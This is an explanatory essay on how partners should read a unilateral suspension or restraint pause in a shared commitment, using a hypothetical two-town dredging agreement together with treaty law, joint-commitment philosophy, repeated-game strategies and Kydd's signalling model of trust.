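# How partners read a unilateral pause in a shared commitment

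## What a unilateral pause is, and what partners must infer from it

A unilateral pause is a temporary stop that one party to a joint undertaking makes without first getting the others' agreement. A government may stop carrying out its part of a treaty, an ally may hold back troops it promised, or a company may halt work that its competitors are watching. The partners can see that something has stopped, but they usually have to infer why, and they often have to act before they find out.

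In a hypothetical example, two towns share a river, with Overton upstream and Netherton downstream. Years ago they agreed that each would dredge its own stretch every spring, since silt in either stretch raises the risk of floods in both, and both have kept to the agreement. This March the mayor of Netherton writes to Overton that her town is stopping its dredging "for now". The letter is polite and gives no date for resuming. Overton's council has to interpret the letter to decide whether to dredge its own stretch this year and whether to go ahead with a bridge that the two towns were planning to build together.

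### Suspension, withdrawal, violation and restraint

The dredging agreement is a shared commitment, meaning an undertaking in which each party owes its part to the others, or the others rely on it, whether or not a court could enforce it. Netherton's letter announces a suspension, which is a declared and supposedly temporary stop in performing one's part. If the letter had said that Netherton was leaving the agreement for good, it would have announced a withdrawal. If Netherton had stopped dredging without sending a letter and hoped nobody upstream would notice, that would have been a violation, which is non-performance without notice or any claimed right.

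The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argues in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a state which leaves a treaty under its exit clause faces different prospects of punishment and different effects on its reputation than a state which breaks the treaty. States can often shirk their obligations in secret, so a state that announces its departure and opens itself to scrutiny shows a kind of respect for the rules. A party that openly suspends its commitment can claim some of the same credit, but perhaps less, because a party that withdraws normally gives up the benefits of membership along with the burdens. Netherton has only suspended its commitment, and may hope that Overton will go on dredging and keep the river low for both of them.

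A party's label for its own act does not settle what the act was. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, notes that a state that tries to leave a treaty without meeting its conditions for withdrawal remains a party, and may be in breach if it stops performing. He also describes states that quit international organisations whose founding treaties had no exit clause. They soon rejoined, accepted the description of their absence as a temporary cessation of participation, and paid part of the dues they had missed, so their withdrawals were eventually treated much like suspensions.

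All of these stops take away something the partner was getting. A restraint pause instead gives the partner something. It is a temporary halt to an activity that the party was free to continue, such as testing a weapon or training an AI model. Suppose Netherton also digs gravel from the riverbed, which weakens Overton's banks but breaks no agreement. If Netherton halts the digging "for now", Overton gets a benefit it had no claim to. The mayor's two letters could differ by only one noun, but Overton should read them in opposite ways.

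The line can be hard to draw because it depends on which party is affected. A government that calls off a military exercise withholds training its ally was counting on, but also spares its adversary a threat. The line can also move over time. In *Joint Commitment*, Margaret Gilbert (2015) describes someone who regularly brings food to a homeless person nearby, having never promised or even decided to keep doing so. The homeless person now relies on the food, and perhaps the giver has become morally committed to continue. Similarly, if Netherton leaves the gravel alone for ten years and Overton builds houses on the bank in the meantime, Overton may see renewed digging as a breach.

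### Trust, and why the two kinds of pause point in opposite directions

The trust that matters for reading a pause is the probability one party assigns to the other being trustworthy. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, take this definition from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. In his model, each side is one of two types and knows only its own. A trustworthy type prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates, while an untrustworthy type prefers to exploit.

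Neither a trustworthy nor an untrustworthy party wants to cooperate and be exploited. A trustworthy party may therefore stop cooperating out of fear, so a stop by itself cannot prove bad intentions. The types differ in what they give up by cooperating. In Yoder and Haynes's account of Kydd's argument, both types lose equally if the other side exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type gains from exploiting the other side, so only that type forgoes a gain when it cooperates. A state that cuts its offensive forces gives up little if it never meant to attack anyone, and a good deal if it did. Such restraint is a costly signal, an act that is informative because an untrustworthy type would give up more by doing it than a trustworthy one would.

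A suspension has the opposite effect. The untrustworthy type finds continued performance most irksome and would most like to stop while its partner carries on. With nothing else to go on, Overton should trust Netherton somewhat less after the letter about dredging and somewhat more after a letter about gravel. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, determines by how much.

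Both inferences can fail. Partners learn something from a restraint pause only if the pausing party could have gained by carrying on. Netherton gives up nothing by halting its digging in a month when the river is frozen. Sceptics about signalling, whom Yoder and Haynes call offensive realists, similarly argue that hostile states will also behave cooperatively, and wait, when exploitation is difficult or unlikely to succeed. They add that even a benign state may not dare to show restraint when doing so is really dangerous. A suspension may come from a party that has no choice.

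Defining trust as a probability about preferences also leaves out competence. If Netherton stops because its dredger has been leaking oil, Overton learns that Netherton's mayor is willing to admit a fault, but also that her town has been running a defective machine, possibly for years. Overton could reasonably trust Netherton's intentions more while trusting its competence at dredging less.

### Five readings of a suspension

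Partners can guess wrong, with serious consequences. The article *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because policy-makers misread the other side's motives. Overton could read the mayor's letter in at least five ways.

The most innocent reason for a pause is an outside shock. A storm has wrecked the dredger, or the town has run out of money, and Netherton would keep its commitment if it could. Overton learns almost nothing about Netherton's type from this, since storms hit trustworthy and untrustworthy towns alike.

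The letter may instead be a bargaining move. Netherton may want a larger share of the bridge money and have stopped the thing that Overton will miss in order to get it. States have even withdrawn completely as a way to bargain. Helfer's 2005 article describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, to press them to change, and later returned to both. Bargaining does not mark a party as an untrustworthy type, because a party that wants better terms can still prefer cooperating on the old terms to exploiting its partner.

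Netherton may instead be responding to a breach by Overton. International law lets a state suspend a treaty that another party has materially breached. This is the only explanation for which Overton has much of the evidence, since it knows whether it dredged properly last year. But that evidence is of limited help, because the two towns can honestly disagree about what proper dredging required.

The pause may also be a first step towards exit. Netherton may have decided, or half decided, to leave and want to see how Overton reacts before saying so. Until Netherton takes further steps, the pause looks like any other suspension.

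Finally, Netherton may want to repair a fault before going on. The dredger still works, but it leaks, and the town would rather miss a season than pollute the river. Partners can easily confuse this kind of pause with a shock, because the party says it cannot perform properly, even though it chose to stop. They can also confuse it with exit, because repairs run late and nobody can say in March when they will be done.

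Several of these can be true at once. A town with a leaking dredger may need to repair it, but if the town also has a grievance about the bridge, it may prolong the repairs until the negotiations end.

### What evidence separates the readings

Each reading leads Overton to expect something different while the pause lasts.

| Reading | What stops | What would end the pause | What the party does meanwhile |
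|---|---|---|---|
| Outside shock | Whatever the shock has hit, including duties owed to others | The shock passes | Performs what it still can and rebuilds the rest |
| Bargaining move | The part that the partner values most | A concession | Negotiates, and stays ready to resume at once |
| Answer to a breach | Something about as large as the alleged breach | The partner performs again | Sets out its complaint and keeps to the other terms |
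| First step towards exit | Often a little at first, then more | Nothing that the party will name | Sells equipment, moves staff, makes other arrangements |
| Repair of a fault | The faulty part and what depends on it | The repaired part passes a test | Spends money on the repair and shows the work |

Some of this evidence is much easier to fake than the rest. Notice is easy to give, and all five kinds of suspension include it, so it rules out a violation and little else. The timing of the notice is more informative. A letter in October gives Overton the winter to hire a second dredger, and a town that hoped to profit from Overton's exposure would have no reason to send it so early. A letter right before the season could come from such a town or from one whose dredger has just sunk.

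The stated reason is also weak evidence unless Overton can check it. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, points out that people who say they cannot go on tend to forestall all argument, and that the plea works "whether used honestly or not". A plea such as "Our dredger is leaking" is considerably better evidence if it comes with an offer to let Overton's engineer inspect the dredger on Tuesday.

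An end date gives Overton something to hold Netherton to, and a missed date is itself evidence. But the lack of a date should not count heavily against a party that is repairing a fault, because an honest party may not know how long the work will take. It can still name the test that the repaired machine must pass and let someone else judge the result, since the condition binds Netherton to very little if Netherton alone decides when the dredger is fit.

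Continued inspection is harder to fake, because a party with something to hide risks more by allowing it than anyone else does. If Overton's surveyors have always measured the riverbed on both stretches, and Netherton keeps letting them in, Overton can at least see that the pause covers only what was stated in the letter. A party that stops inspections along with performance has widened the pause. Repairs to a dredger do not explain that, but a bargaining motive or an exit might.

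What the party does during the pause is probably the best evidence of its intentions, because it costs money and is hard to undo. A town that buys new seals for its dredger means to dredge, unlike one that sells the dredger. But this evidence arrives late. Overton has to decide in April whether to dredge, and by the time it knows what Netherton did over the summer, it may have suspended its own part in reply (a reciprocal suspension). Netherton would then have to work out what Overton's letter meant.

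### Why a partner may feel wronged when it has lost little

Suppose the winter was dry, the river carried hardly any silt, and the missed season did Overton no harm. Overton's council may still be angry. Part of that anger is worry about next year, which a fall in trust explains. The rest is a sense that Netherton had no right to decide the matter alone, which Gilbert's theory of joint commitment is an attempt to explain.

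In Gilbert's example from the 2022 paper, José and Marta are walking to the bank together when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand an explanation, demand that he walk on, and rebuke him. A bystander who sees the same thing is not obviously in that position. Gilbert treats Marta's standing as the counterpart of José's obligation to keep walking, which he owes to her and to nobody else on the street.

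Gilbert traces the obligation to how the walk began. Marta and José each openly expressed a readiness to be committed to it together, and each knew that the other had. On Gilbert's account, that is enough to create a joint commitment, which binds the two of them as one. In the 2015 paper, Sophia decides on her own to have lunch at a certain café, and she can drop the plan by changing her mind. A joint commitment has two authors, so neither can cancel it alone, and because Marta is one of them, she can call José to order when he departs from it. Gilbert insists that the goal need not be good. Two people engaged in something wicked have the same standing to complain of each other, though they ought not to use it.

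Announcing a stop does not remove the other party's grievance. If José says "I'm going back home", Marta may still feel that he should have sought her agreement first. Similarly, Netherton's courteous letter leaves the dredging agreement in force and unfulfilled. Gilbert allows that a party may be justified, all things considered, in failing to perform before both have released each other. So Netherton can be right to stop a leaking dredger and still have to answer to Overton for it.

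The rule has an exception when the parties understood from the start that either could stop. If Patty falls in with Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking for as long as it suits them both, he has nothing to complain of when she says she is stopping. Similarly, a partner who signs an agreement with an escape clause, a term that permits temporary non-performance under stated conditions or at a stated cost, has already agreed to some pauses.

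Many philosophers think Gilbert asks too much, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* reports that they object most often to her claim that no participant may leave without the others' permission. People drop out of joint activities when circumstances change, and it seems odd that they should need permission to do so. The entry describes Abraham Roth's weaker view, on which each participant might have the authority to revise the shared plan when circumstances change, and the others would have to accept the revision unless they thought it a mistake. Michael Bratman, another leading theorist of shared action, holds that mutual obligations are typical of acting together but not essential to it. Where they exist, he derives them from the ordinary moral principle that people should live up to expectations they have deliberately created in others.

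Kopec and Miller (2018), in *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, describe a case in which the obligation seems to be absent. A shop manager tells two strangers that each will win a voucher if together they fetch four ingredients within twenty seconds. The buzzer sounds before they can speak, and each runs to a different side of the shop. They are plainly acting together. Yet if one gave up and went back to her ordinary shopping, Kopec and Miller think the other would have no real standing to rebuke her, because she never agreed to anything. Readers may not share this intuition, and Kopec and Miller concede that the abandoned shopper might be irritated.

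The objection makes only a limited difference to the two towns. They made an agreement, and Netherton led Overton to count on it, so Bratman's principle gives Overton a complaint even if Gilbert's theory is wrong. On Roth's view, Netherton may stop without asking, but Overton still gets to judge whether stopping was a mistake, and it can hardly do that without being told why Netherton stopped. The objection has more force where the parties have no agreement and each holds back because the others seem to be doing the same. If one of them stops holding back, the others may be worse off and furious, even though it owed them nothing.

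Having the standing to make a demand doesn't always make it wise to do so. Gilbert suggests that Marta might begin by asking José whether anything is wrong, and help him to go on if there is. Overton could likewise send its own engineer to inspect the dredger before drawing conclusions about the other town.

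## How repeated games say a partner should respond to a pause

Overton and Netherton face the same choice every spring, so Overton's answer to this year's letter will affect what Netherton does in later years. Game theorists study such situations with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. For the towns, cooperating means dredging and defecting means leaving the work to the neighbour.

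*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses the customary payoffs. Each town gets 3 points (the reward, R) in a year when both dredge and 1 point (the punishment, P) when neither does. If only one town dredges, it gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S), and the other gets 5 (the temptation, T) because it has a passable river without paying for the dredging. In any single year a town does better by stopping, whatever its neighbour does, but if both stop, each gets 1 point instead of 3.

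Both towns are untrustworthy types in Kydd's sense, because each gets a payoff of 5 from exploiting its partner and 3 from cooperating with it. They may still keep dredging for years.

### What the future has to be worth

Suppose each town will dredge until the other fails to, and then never dredge again. A town that keeps dredging gets 3 points every year. A town that stops gets 5 points once and 1 point a year from then on. To compare the two, let δ (the discount factor) be what a point next year is worth today. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, δ can equally well stand for the probability that the players will meet again, with little change to the mathematics. Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ) and defection is worth T + δP/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when

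δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Below 0.5, no threat will keep both towns dredging every year, because permanent defection is the worst that either can do to the other.

Permanent punishment leaves no room for mistakes. If Netherton misses one spring by accident, neither town ever dredges again.

### How one mistake spreads

Tit-for-tat is a milder rule. A player cooperates at first, then does whatever the other player did last time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and tit-for-tat won. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants all knew the results of the first. Axelrod said it won because a player using it never defects first, answers every defection, goes back to cooperating as soon as the other side does, and is easy to predict.

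Tit-for-tat does much worse when players make mistakes. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2024) traces what happens when one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. The table applies this example to the towns, with Netherton making the mistake in year 2, and compares tit-for-tat with a more contrite version of the rule. Each cell lists Overton first.

| Year | Tit-for-tat | Points | Contrite tit-for-tat | Points |
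|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dredges, dredges | 3, 3 | Dredges, dredges | 3, 3 |
| 2 | Dredges, stops by mistake | 0, 5 | Dredges, stops by mistake | 0, 5 |
| 3 | Stops, dredges | 5, 0 | Stops, dredges | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Dredges, stops | 0, 5 | Dredges, dredges | 3, 3 |
| 5 | Stops, dredges | 5, 0 | Dredges, dredges | 3, 3 |

Under plain tit-for-tat, each town stops the year after the other does. Each averages 2.5 points a year instead of 3, though neither wants the quarrel. A second mistake of the same kind makes both towns stop in the same year. They then keep copying each other, so both stop every year and each gets 1 point a year.

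### Generosity and contrition

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which a player always answers cooperation with cooperation but randomly forgives a fixed share of defections. Boerlijst and colleagues put that share at one third.

That share is the most a partner can forgive without making cheating worthwhile. Suppose Overton forgives with probability q, and both towns care about next year almost as much as this one. If Netherton stops for one year and then resumes, it gains T − R = 2 points. The following year, Overton retaliates with probability 1 − q. If it does, Netherton loses R − S = 3 points. Netherton gains nothing overall as long as 3(1 − q) ≥ 2, so q can be at most 1/3. Netherton could also stop for good and average 1 + 4q points a year, but that beats 3 only if q is above 1/2, so the limit is still 1/3.

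At this rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations, on average, before somebody forgives. Impatient partners have to forgive less often to deter cheating. If a point next year is worth 0.9 points today, the limit on forgiveness falls to about 26%. If it is worth less than two thirds of a point, even plain tit-for-tat is too lenient to deter cheating.

Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed, instead keeps track of each player's standing. A player is provoked when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Cooperating, or defecting when provoked, leaves a player in good standing, and any other defection puts it in bad standing. A contrite player cooperates unless provoked. In the table, Netherton loses its good standing in year 2, so it dredges in year 3 and accepts Overton's retaliation. Overton keeps its good standing because it was provoked, and both towns dredge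 from year 4. Each town gets a total of 5 points over years 2 and 3 instead of 6. If Overton had simply forgiven the lapse, it would have lost 3 points while Netherton kept its gain of 2.

Herrera and Kydd distinguish two problems that call for different remedies. In an implementation error, a party defects without meaning to, and both sides know what happened. Their examples include the American bombing of the Chinese embassy during the Kosovo war in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. In a divergent perception, one side believes it cooperated and the other sees a defection. Contrition repairs implementation errors. But if Overton wrongly believes that Netherton skipped its dredging, Netherton has no reason to be contrite and sees Overton's retaliation as an unprovoked defection. Boerlijst and colleagues note that two contrite players then fall into the same cycle of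 retaliation as two plain tit-for-tat players. Generosity works in both cases, because a player who forgives at random doesn't have to agree with the other about who defected first.

The best remedy also depends on the partner's strategy. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, simulations and theory to study errors in carrying out a chosen move. They found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to such errors, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

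Herrera and Kydd looked for rules that would suit partners who disagree about the past. In one of these rules, a player retaliates when exploited but returns to cooperation after a round in which both sides defected, no matter who began it. This rule did well in their simulated tournaments, as did waiting for two defections in a row before retaliating. They see a similar pattern in relations between China and the United States after the violence at Tiananmen Square in 1989. The two governments punished each other for a while and then went back to cooperating, though they never agreed about who had acted wrongly. One case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for it, but this one does show that partners can sometimes resume cooperation without settling who was at fault.

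### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Partners may also be unable to observe each other's conduct directly. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members have agreed to limit their output to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak. The firms therefore settle on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then limit their output again.

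In equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to, so they all know that a low price means weak demand, but they start the price war anyway. If they held off whenever they believed weak demand had caused the low price, a firm could overproduce and the others would blame weak demand.

In an earlier model by James Friedman, firms respond to suspected cheating by abandoning their restraint forever. That threat is harmless if demand is certain, because they never have to carry it out. But when demand fluctuates, bad luck will eventually trigger the punishment even if no one cheats, so the firms have good reason to make it no longer than deterrence requires.

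The towns would be in the same position if neither could see the other's dredging and both had to judge by the height of the river in May. Suppose the river always runs high when a town cheats, and also runs high one year in ten when both dredge. Suppose too that a point next year is worth 0.9 points today. Permanent punishment would end cooperation after ten years on average. If both towns instead stopped dredging for two years after each high river, neither would gain by cheating, and they would average about 2.7 points a year indefinitely. Stopping for only one year would not deter cheating.

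### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, so they always agree on whether they are in a price war. Many partners lack this shared evidence. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, separate three things one party may not know about another. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do. Misperception is a faulty view of what it did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has seen, or how much it now trusts you. Netherton faces misunderstanding as soon as it posts the letter, because it can't tell how Overton's council will take it.

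Their game differs from the prisoner's dilemma because its ordinary players are trustworthy types. An ordinary player gets 1 from peace, 0 from mutual conflict, g (less than 1) from exploiting a peaceful partner, and −l from being exploited. "Bad" players always act aggressively.

Mistrust alone can start a conflict. If both sides act at once, an ordinary player will risk peace only if the probability that its partner is bad is at most (1 − g)/(1 − g + l), which is one third when g is 0.5 and l is 1. Peace requires both sides to be within this limit. Even a player whom everyone knows to be peaceful will act aggressively if it suspects its partner enough, and the partner, expecting this, will do the same.

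Misperception can start a conflict when the players act in turn. Suppose a player thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner is bad, a bad partner always looks hostile, and one peaceful act in ten looks hostile. After a single hostile-looking act, Bayes' rule raises the 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71%. The harm need not last if both players can see that the act looked hostile. The player who acted peacefully then knows why its partner has turned aggressive, and keeps offering peace until the partner sees the offer correctly. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two ordinary players who start with enough trust are then certain to settle into peace eventually.

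When only the observer knows what it saw, one early mistake can lead to permanent conflict. Say Overton acts peacefully and Netherton misreads the act as aggressive. Netherton's suspicion rises to 71%, and it acts aggressively on its next turn. Overton doesn't know that Netherton misread it but allows for the possibility, so its own suspicion rises only to 57%. But with these payoffs a player will open with a peaceful act only if its suspicion is below about 44%, so Overton turns aggressive too. Netherton learns nothing from this, because even an ordinary Overton would now behave that way, and neither side tries peace again.

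Forgetting how a quarrel began can help end it. Suppose new officials take over who know only that relations are bad. The longer the two sides have had to fall into a quarrel by accident, the less the officials can infer from it about either side's motives, so they eventually try peace again. The result is a cycle of conflict and peace. Making errors rarer helps little, because a hostile-looking act is then stronger evidence of hostile intent. With the numbers above, players who misread one peaceful act in ten make a fresh start every 4 rounds, and at least one side acts aggressively in about 23% of rounds. If they misread only one in a hundred, they wait 30 rounds for a fresh start, and the share falls only to about 14%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that it does not fall to zero even as errors become vanishingly rare.

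These results depend on the assumption that players care only about their immediate payoff, so nobody makes peace now in order to benefit later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that leaders who look further ahead, or whose gestures are hard to misread, might break the trap. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 Rugby World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's national team, until then associated with apartheid.

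### What carries over to an announced pause

Netherton's letter fits none of these models exactly. Overton knows that Netherton stopped the dredging deliberately, but not why. Green and Porter say that their assumptions do not suit an industry in which transactions are few and publicly announced. Netherton's pause was also announced openly, in a formal letter to the only other party.

Some of their reasoning still applies to the excuse. If Overton accepted every story about a leaking dredger, Netherton could tell one each spring. Unless Overton can check, it may have to penalise pauses somewhat, even when it believes Netherton. An inspection by Overton's engineer would remove most of that need. Green and Porter also assume that firms cannot single out a suspected cheat, whereas after an announced pause everyone knows who has stopped. When several parties share a commitment, the others can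 often keep honouring it among themselves.

Random forgiveness is poorly suited to a pause. A generous player forgives one defection in three because it can't tell an accident from cheating, but Overton can look at what Netherton does during the pause and treat a repair differently from exploitation. The models also concern lapses that last one round, whereas a suspension "for now" may last several years, and Overton would get 0 points in each year it went on dredging alone.

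Contrition is a better guide if Netherton accepts that it owes something. It could offer to dredge alone next year or pay for a hired dredger this year. But if Netherton says it stopped because Overton dredged badly last spring, each town believes the other is in bad standing, and neither will make amends. Herrera and Kydd describe the outbreak of the First World War as this kind of dispute. The two sides largely agreed on the sequence of events, but the Allies thought Germany had started the war by invading Belgium, and Germany thought Russia had started it by mobilising. Partners in such a dispute probably do better with a limited response that ends on a fixed date, whoever was at fault.

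The danger of misunderstanding is almost the same when a pause is announced, because neither side can see how the other interprets it. Overton may read the letter as a first step towards exit and stop dredging in reply. Netherton, which only wanted to fix a leak, would then think Overton had seized on an excuse to stop. Overton can reduce the risk by writing back to say how it has read the letter and what would change its mind, though this helps only if Netherton believes the reply.

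δ must also be at least 0.5, and a pause can itself push it below that. Suppose the towns are patient, and Overton used to think the agreement had a 90% chance each year of lasting another. If the letter lowers that estimate to 45%, the future is no longer worth enough to keep Overton dredging, and it may stop even if it thinks no worse of Netherton's motives.

### Why theory cannot pick the response

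In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The folk theorem shows that repeated games have a great many of these equilibria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has one for every rate of cooperation, from never to always. If the towns are patient enough, punishing each lapse for two years is an equilibrium, and so are punishing it for ever and never dredging at all.

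Theorists can rule out some responses by requiring that players would actually want to carry out their threats. Plain tit-for-tat generally fails this test. After a single lapse by a tit-for-tat partner, a patient town that lets it pass gets 3 points a year, while one that retaliates sets off the alternating quarrel and averages 2.5. But a version of the folk theorem also holds under this requirement, so a wide range of responses remains.

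Whether a partner's pause ends the commitment therefore depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do next, and the theory does not settle what those expectations will be. Two towns that have always excused each other's bad years might keep their agreement after one sends a letter announcing a pause. The same letter might end the agreement between two towns that have the same payoffs but often threaten to walk away.

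## What signalling models say a pause reveals

Netherton's own conduct is the obvious basis for Overton's expectations about it. If the council can put a number on how much it trusted Netherton before the letter, and on how often each type of town suspends its part, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should trust Netherton afterwards.

### How far trust should fall

Suppose Overton's trust in Netherton stood at 0.8. Suppose also that a trustworthy town has a 0.1 chance of suspending in any year, because dredgers break and budgets run out, while an untrustworthy town has a 0.5 chance. Before the letter came, the chance that Netherton was trustworthy and would suspend was 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that it was untrustworthy and would suspend was 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Overton's trust should now be the trustworthy share of the total:

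0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 0.44.

A partner whose trust was 0.95 before the same letter would end at 0.79. Both partners reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but only one now thinks Netherton is probably untrustworthy.

The calculation is easier in odds. An untrustworthy town is five times as likely to suspend, so the letter divides the odds that Netherton is trustworthy by five. Overton's odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 5, and the more trusting partner's odds of 19 to 1 become 3.8 to 1. If Netherton suspends again the next year for unrelated reasons, the odds shrink by another factor of five, which leaves the more trusting partner with a probability of 0.43 and Overton with 0.14. Trust recovers more slowly, because a year of normal dredging multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Even after a single suspension, Overton would need three such years to get back to a probability of 0.8.

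Nobody can look up the 0.1 and the 0.5, and much of the argument in Overton's council will be about them. A councillor who thinks an untrustworthy town is only twice as likely to suspend will end up at 0.67. The ratio between the two chances matters, not their absolute size. If they were 0.01 and 0.05, the letter would be much more surprising but would reduce trust by the same amount.

Now suppose storms stop both types in one year out of twenty, which accounts for 0.05 of the 0.1 and 0.05 of the 0.5. If Overton's engineer confirms that a storm sank the dredger, trust stays at 0.8, because a storm is equally likely to stop either type. If the engineer finds that there was no storm, trust should fall to 0.31, because Overton has ruled out the most innocent explanation. The 0.44 is the average of these two trust levels, weighted by how likely each finding is.

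### Kydd's two-round game

Whether 0.44 is enough to continue depends on what is at stake next. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, developed a theory of how wary parties can reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes tabulate payoffs for a two-round version of his game.

| What happens | A trustworthy town gets | An untrustworthy town gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both towns cooperate | 2 | 1 |
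| It stops while its partner cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while its partner stops | −1 | −1 |

For the two towns, the opening round could be this spring's dredging and the final round the bridge they were planning. The towns choose simultaneously in each round, and between rounds each sees what the other did and revises its trust. A weight, α, multiplies the payoffs in the opening round and measures how much the dredging matters compared with the bridge.

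In the final round an untrustworthy town stops, since it does at least as well by stopping whatever its partner does. A trustworthy town has to think about its partner. If its trust is t, and it expects a trustworthy partner to cooperate, then cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, and stopping is worth t. It should cooperate when

3t − 1 ≥ t, which means t ≥ 0.5.

At 0.44, Overton should pull out of the bridge, even though it is trustworthy itself and thinks there is nearly an even chance that Netherton is too. The partner at 0.79 should keep building. With these numbers, any partner whose trust started above 0.83 can still go ahead after one suspension.

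The threshold of 0.5 comes from the payoffs, and a riskier project needs more trust. If Overton lost 3 points instead of 1 when left with half a bridge, the threshold would be 0.75. The threshold also assumes that a trustworthy Netherton will turn up to build, which it will do only if it trusts Overton enough. A suspension can therefore end the project even when Overton takes it calmly, if Netherton expects Overton to take it badly.

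### Why the stakes must be neither trivial nor ruinous

An untrustworthy town may dredge this spring just so that Overton will trust it with the bridge. Whether doing so benefits the town depends on α.

Suppose both towns begin with trust t, and a town that stops in the opening round gets no cooperation in the final one. An untrustworthy town that dredges gives up α points whatever its partner does, because it gets 1 instead of 2 or −1 instead of 0. In return, it has a chance t of having a trustworthy partner that it can exploit over the bridge for 2 points. So it will pretend to be trustworthy as long as α is less than 2t.

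A trustworthy town also loses α by dredging if its partner stops, but it gains α if its partner dredges too. Its average loss is only α(1 − 2t), and its prize, a finished bridge with a trustworthy partner, is also worth 2t. It will therefore accept stakes at which an untrustworthy town would rather take its profit at once. This difference underlies Kydd's central result, that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

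Game theorists call an equilibrium "pooling" when both types behave alike, "separating" when they behave differently, and "mixed" when a type acts at random. Yoder and Haynes describe four such equilibria of the game, and the payoffs above determine the boundaries between them.

| Trust and stakes | Opening round | Trust after cooperation | Trust after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of 0.5 or more, α below 2t | Both types cooperate (cooperative pooling) | Unchanged | Bayes' rule gives no answer |
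| Trust below 0.5, α below 2t | Trustworthy towns cooperate and untrustworthy ones sometimes do (mixed) | Rises part of the way | Falls to 0 |
| α above 2t, but low enough for a trustworthy town to risk | Only trustworthy towns cooperate (separating) | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0 |
| Trust below 0.5, α above 2t/(1 − 2t) | Both types stop (competitive pooling) | Bayes' rule gives no answer | Unchanged |

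The last column matters most for a suspension, because the same stop can reveal Netherton's type completely or not at all. When the stakes are so high that any frightened town would stop, Overton learns nothing about Netherton from the stop. At intermediate stakes, a stop fully reveals Netherton's type. Under cooperative pooling, neither type is expected to stop, so Overton can't calculate what a stop means and must decide for itself what sort of town would do it. In practice, storms and leaks sometimes stop trustworthy towns too, which is why the example used probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1.

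A good record is not always strong evidence that a partner is trustworthy. If trust is 0.8 on both sides, untrustworthy towns will keep dredging unless the dredging matters more than 1.6 times as much as the bridge. Overton may cite the twenty springs in which Netherton dredged faithfully, but an untrustworthy Netherton would have dredged too, at least while it knew the bridge was coming.

Everyone stopping in both rounds is also an equilibrium, at any level of trust and any stakes. Kydd sets it aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, arguing that parties with enough trust are unlikely to coordinate on the worse outcome when a better one is available. That seems reasonable for two towns that talk to each other, but less clearly so for two governments that don't.

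### The offensive realists' objection

Offensive realists doubt that restraint can reveal a state's intentions, because they think the stakes are always either too low for restraint to be informative or too high for a state to risk it. Yoder and Haynes call this a "Goldilocks problem." On this view, a prudent state has to assume the worst about everyone and learns nothing useful from a pause.

Kydd replied that suitable stakes always exist. He wrote in his 2005 book, as quoted by Yoder and Haynes, that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The payoffs above support his claim. When trust is below 0.5, a gesture separates the types if α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), and the upper limit is always above the lower one. When trust is lower, the parties only need to start with smaller stakes.

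But the room for error shrinks quickly as trust falls. At a trust of 0.4, the opening step can matter anywhere from 0.8 to 4 times as much as the project it leads to. At 0.2 the range is 0.4 to 0.67. At 0.05, which may be more realistic for bitter rivals, it is 0.100 to 0.111. No government can judge the importance of a gesture that precisely, and its rival would have to reach the same judgement. A workable range still exists, contrary to what the realists claim, but parties who badly mistrust each other might miss it nearly every time.

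Yoder and Haynes reach a mixed conclusion for a different reason. They consider offensive realism incoherent as a theory of rational states because a rational state can't ignore informative signals. The theory may still describe how people behave, and players in their laboratory version of the game cooperated much less than Kydd's model predicts.

*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends starting with small agreements, so that neither party risks much in finding out whether the other is sincere. Kydd's model supports this advice, provided each step requires some sacrifice. A joint letterhead, for example, is too small a step to rebuild trust, because an untrustworthy town would also agree to it.

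### What a restraint pause adds

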